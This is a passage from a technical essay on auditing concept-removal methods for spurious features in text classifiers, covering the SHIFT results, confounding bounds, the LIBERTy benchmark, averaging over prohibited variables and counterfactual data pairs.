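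$$\left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{minority})}{\text{Acc}^*(\text{minority})}\,\right|,$$

where Acc is the accuracy of the classifier under test and Acc\* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. A score of 0 means that the two do equally well. On synthetic text, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with how much predictions changed when the researchers edited the concept directly.

The SHIFT results for Pythia provide an example. The minority examples are the female professors and male nurses, who made up half of the test set. Minority accuracy therefore equals the accuracy on profession, minus the rate of matching gender, plus 0.5. For the original classifier this is $0.619 - 0.874 + 0.5 = 0.245$, and after ablation it is $0.885 - 0.540 + 0.5 = 0.845$. A classifier trained on balanced data can stand in for a clean one, and its minority accuracy was about 0.94. The ablation therefore lowered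 the score from

$$\left|1 - \frac{0.245}{0.94}\right| \approx 0.74 \quad\text{to}\quad \left|1 - \frac{0.845}{0.94}\right| \approx 0.10.$$

The same calculation for Gemma gives a misleading score. After ablation without retraining, one of the two minority groups had an accuracy of only 50%. The other must have been at about 99%, since overall minority accuracy was 74.5%. Yet the score of about 0.21 suggests moderate success. The score also can't distinguish reliance on the cue from general damage. If a removal reduced the Pythia classifier to guessing, the classifier would score about 0.47 even though it no longer used gender.

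### When the cue and the label never come apart

Many of these checks need examples that break the association between cue and label, but SHIFT was designed for cases where no such examples are available. The table shows which checks an overseer could still run if the data contained only male professors and female nurses.

| Check | Possible with these data? |
|---|---|
| Drawing the causal diagram | Yes |
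| Testing independence within each label | No, because each profession has only one gender |
| Comparing the three removals | Yes, though the models may differ only on other kinds of input |
| Ablation specificity and feature activity | Yes, with texts written for the purpose |
| Random-feature controls | Yes, by comparing changes in the predictions |
| Clean classifier | No, because each gender has only one profession |
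| Errors by group and spuriousness score | No |
| Changing the cue in the input | Yes, once someone has identified the cue |

The remaining checks can show that a removal is ineffective or has wide side effects, but they can't measure whether the model has become more accurate for female professors, which was the reason for deleting the features.

The last row of the table offers a partial solution. The overseer may not know the cue at the start, but inspecting the features is supposed to reveal it. They can then edit existing biographies or look for a few dozen real ones that break the pattern. A few dozen may be too few to train a classifier but enough to detect a large failure. The overseer could also run the clean-classifier test on a different pair of professions for which biographies of both genders exist, to check whether the gender features also carry information about work, though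 the answer may differ for professors and nurses. None of these tests would detect a second cue that nobody noticed during the inspection.

### Bounds for an uncertain diagram

An overseer who can't settle the causal diagram may still be able to put bounds on the bias a removal could cause. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) derive such bounds in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, for questions like how ventilation affects a patient's breathing. Analysts often compress patients' records into a short representation before estimating an effect. Losing only noise or variables that affect the treatment alone in this step causes no bias, but losing a confounder can. The method doesn't require the analyst to know which variables are which.

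It compares the odds that a patient receives the treatment given the full record, x, with the odds given the compressed version, $\phi$. The number $\Gamma$ is the smallest value for which

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\text{odds of treatment given } x}{\text{odds of treatment given } \phi} \le \Gamma$$

for every patient with that compressed version. If $\Gamma$ is 1, the compression has lost nothing about who gets treated and so introduces no confounding. A larger $\Gamma$ allows more bias.

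Suppose half of the patients with the same compressed record receive a treatment, and 60% of those treated recover, compared with 40% of the others. The apparent effect is 20 percentage points. In this made-up case, the paper's formulas give a true effect between 12 and 27 points if $\Gamma$ is 1.2, so the treatment helps. If $\Gamma$ is 2, the range is −10 to 40 points, so the treatment could help or harm.

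Melnychuk and colleagues tested decision rules that postpone a decision when the range includes zero. On a benchmark based on infant health data, the error rate of one simple network fell from 3.17% to 0.52% on the decisions it still made. Part of this improvement probably comes from postponing the hardest cases. But the error rate rose from 2.36% to 8.73% in one setting for a method that strongly forced treated and untreated patients to look alike.

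An overseer could apply the idea to a deleted feature by treating the original activations as the full record and the edited activations as the compressed one. A wanted feature, such as relevant experience, would be the treatment. Melnychuk and colleagues don't make this extension, which would give bounds on the effect of experience, not on a classifier's errors. The extension could indicate that a removal had lost a confounder, but it couldn't reveal a bad control, because the method assumes that the full record is a valid adjustment set. They also set M-bias aside as rare in practice, citing Ding and Miratrix, and assume that every kind of patient has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. Data in which gender determines profession would violate the equivalent assumption.

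### Rehearsing on data with a known diagram

Toker and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERTy, lets researchers try a removal where they already know each concept's causal role. It contains synthetic job applications, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The causal diagram for each set of texts has at least eight concepts and includes confounders and mediators. GPT-4o wrote the texts from the concept values, a fictional author's background and a template. The background and template stay the same when the researchers change a concept.

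An overseer could train a classifier on one of these datasets, remove a concept and compare the resulting change with the known effects. LEACE did poorly on the symptom data, where its estimates of how concepts affect predictions had an average error of 0.65 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.36 for the best method. Toker and colleagues tested erasure only on these data because a missing symptom has a clear meaning. It is much less clear what an application would look like with its author's gender erased.

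The benchmark also shows why an overseer shouldn't always aim for zero sensitivity. In the job application data, when gender is changed and education, work experience and the other mediators are allowed to respond, the true probabilities of the quality ratings shift by 0.369 in total. A classifier that judged only qualifications would also change its predictions, and forcing it to stop would make it ignore some differences in education and experience.

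The diagrams are plausible, but Toker and colleagues don't present them as accurate models of the world. A removal that fails on a similar diagram deserves suspicion, but success is weaker evidence because the real task may have a different structure.

### Keeping the variable while fitting

When the checks suggest that deletion would do harm, an overseer can sometimes limit the feature's influence in another way. One option is to keep the variable while fitting the model and average over it when making predictions. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method for cases where the law prohibits using race, gender or age but postcodes and credit scores can act as proxies. They aimed to eliminate the proxy effects while keeping the accuracy that those other variables provide. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz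 list a similar idea among possible remedies for proxy discrimination by AI, which is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables.

If S is the prohibited variable and A stands for the permitted ones, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A = a, S = s].$$

This is the adjustment formula applied to an average outcome. In the ratings example, the fitted model is $A + 0.5S$, and averaging over S leaves $A$. The table compares this with two simpler policies.

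| Policy | Prediction | Mean squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Drop S | $1.3A$ | 0.16 |
| Fit with S, then average over it | $A$ | 0.25 |
| Drop both S and A | 0 | 1.85 |

Averaging removes the extra weight of 0.3 that experience would otherwise get as a proxy for self-assurance. It reduces accuracy somewhat compared with dropping S, but far less than also banning experience would.

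In a linear model, averaging gives the same predictions as setting S to its mean. In other models the two can differ. Suppose a logistic model gives log-odds of −4 to people without a feature and 0 to people with it, and half of people have it. The average of the two predicted probabilities is 26%, but setting the feature to its mean of 0.5 gives 12%. Averaging uses only values of the feature that occur, though it can still combine them with other features in unrealistic ways.

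The method has the same causal weaknesses as ablation. If S is a mediator, the method discards part of the wanted signal, and in the employer prestige example it would leave the same penalty for family connections. It also needs examples of every combination of S and A values. If all the professors in the data are men, for example, the data contain no evidence of how the model should treat female professors.

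### Erasing within each label and collecting counterfactual pairs

If the label causes the input, an overseer can erase the cue separately within each label. A version of LEACE by He and colleagues does this for a frozen representation. The conditional penalty from Veitch and colleagues is a related method for use during training. Both methods need labels for the cue during fitting but not afterward.

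Rare combinations make this difficult. Veitch and colleagues calculate their penalty on each small batch of training examples. If female professors make up 2% of the data, about half of all batches of 32 will contain none, so those batches can't be used to compare how the model treats male and female professors. Larger or deliberately balanced batches would help. If the data contain no female professors, neither method can work.

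Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by supplying the missing examples. A person or a set of rules rewrites a text so that only the cue changes, and training then pushes the model to represent both versions the same way. Kumar and colleagues recommend this approach because good pairs don't change the task features, so training on them shouldn't harm a clean classifier. The result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every way the concept appears in text.

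Language models could write such pairs cheaply, but the evidence on their quality is mixed. In an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the reference edits, rewriting texts with language models estimated the effects of concepts better than searching for similar existing texts. On LIBERTy, the best search method did better, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.55 for rewriting. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human edits well but don't reproduce what would really change if the concept were different.

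Whoever writes the pairs also has to decide what else should change. If an edit changes only an applicant's gender, from male to female, training on the pair teaches the model to ignore gender but keep using education and career. If the edit also changes these qualifications to what a woman with the same background would probably have, training teaches the model to ignore those differences too. The choice depends on which causal paths from gender the overseer decides should influence the prediction.
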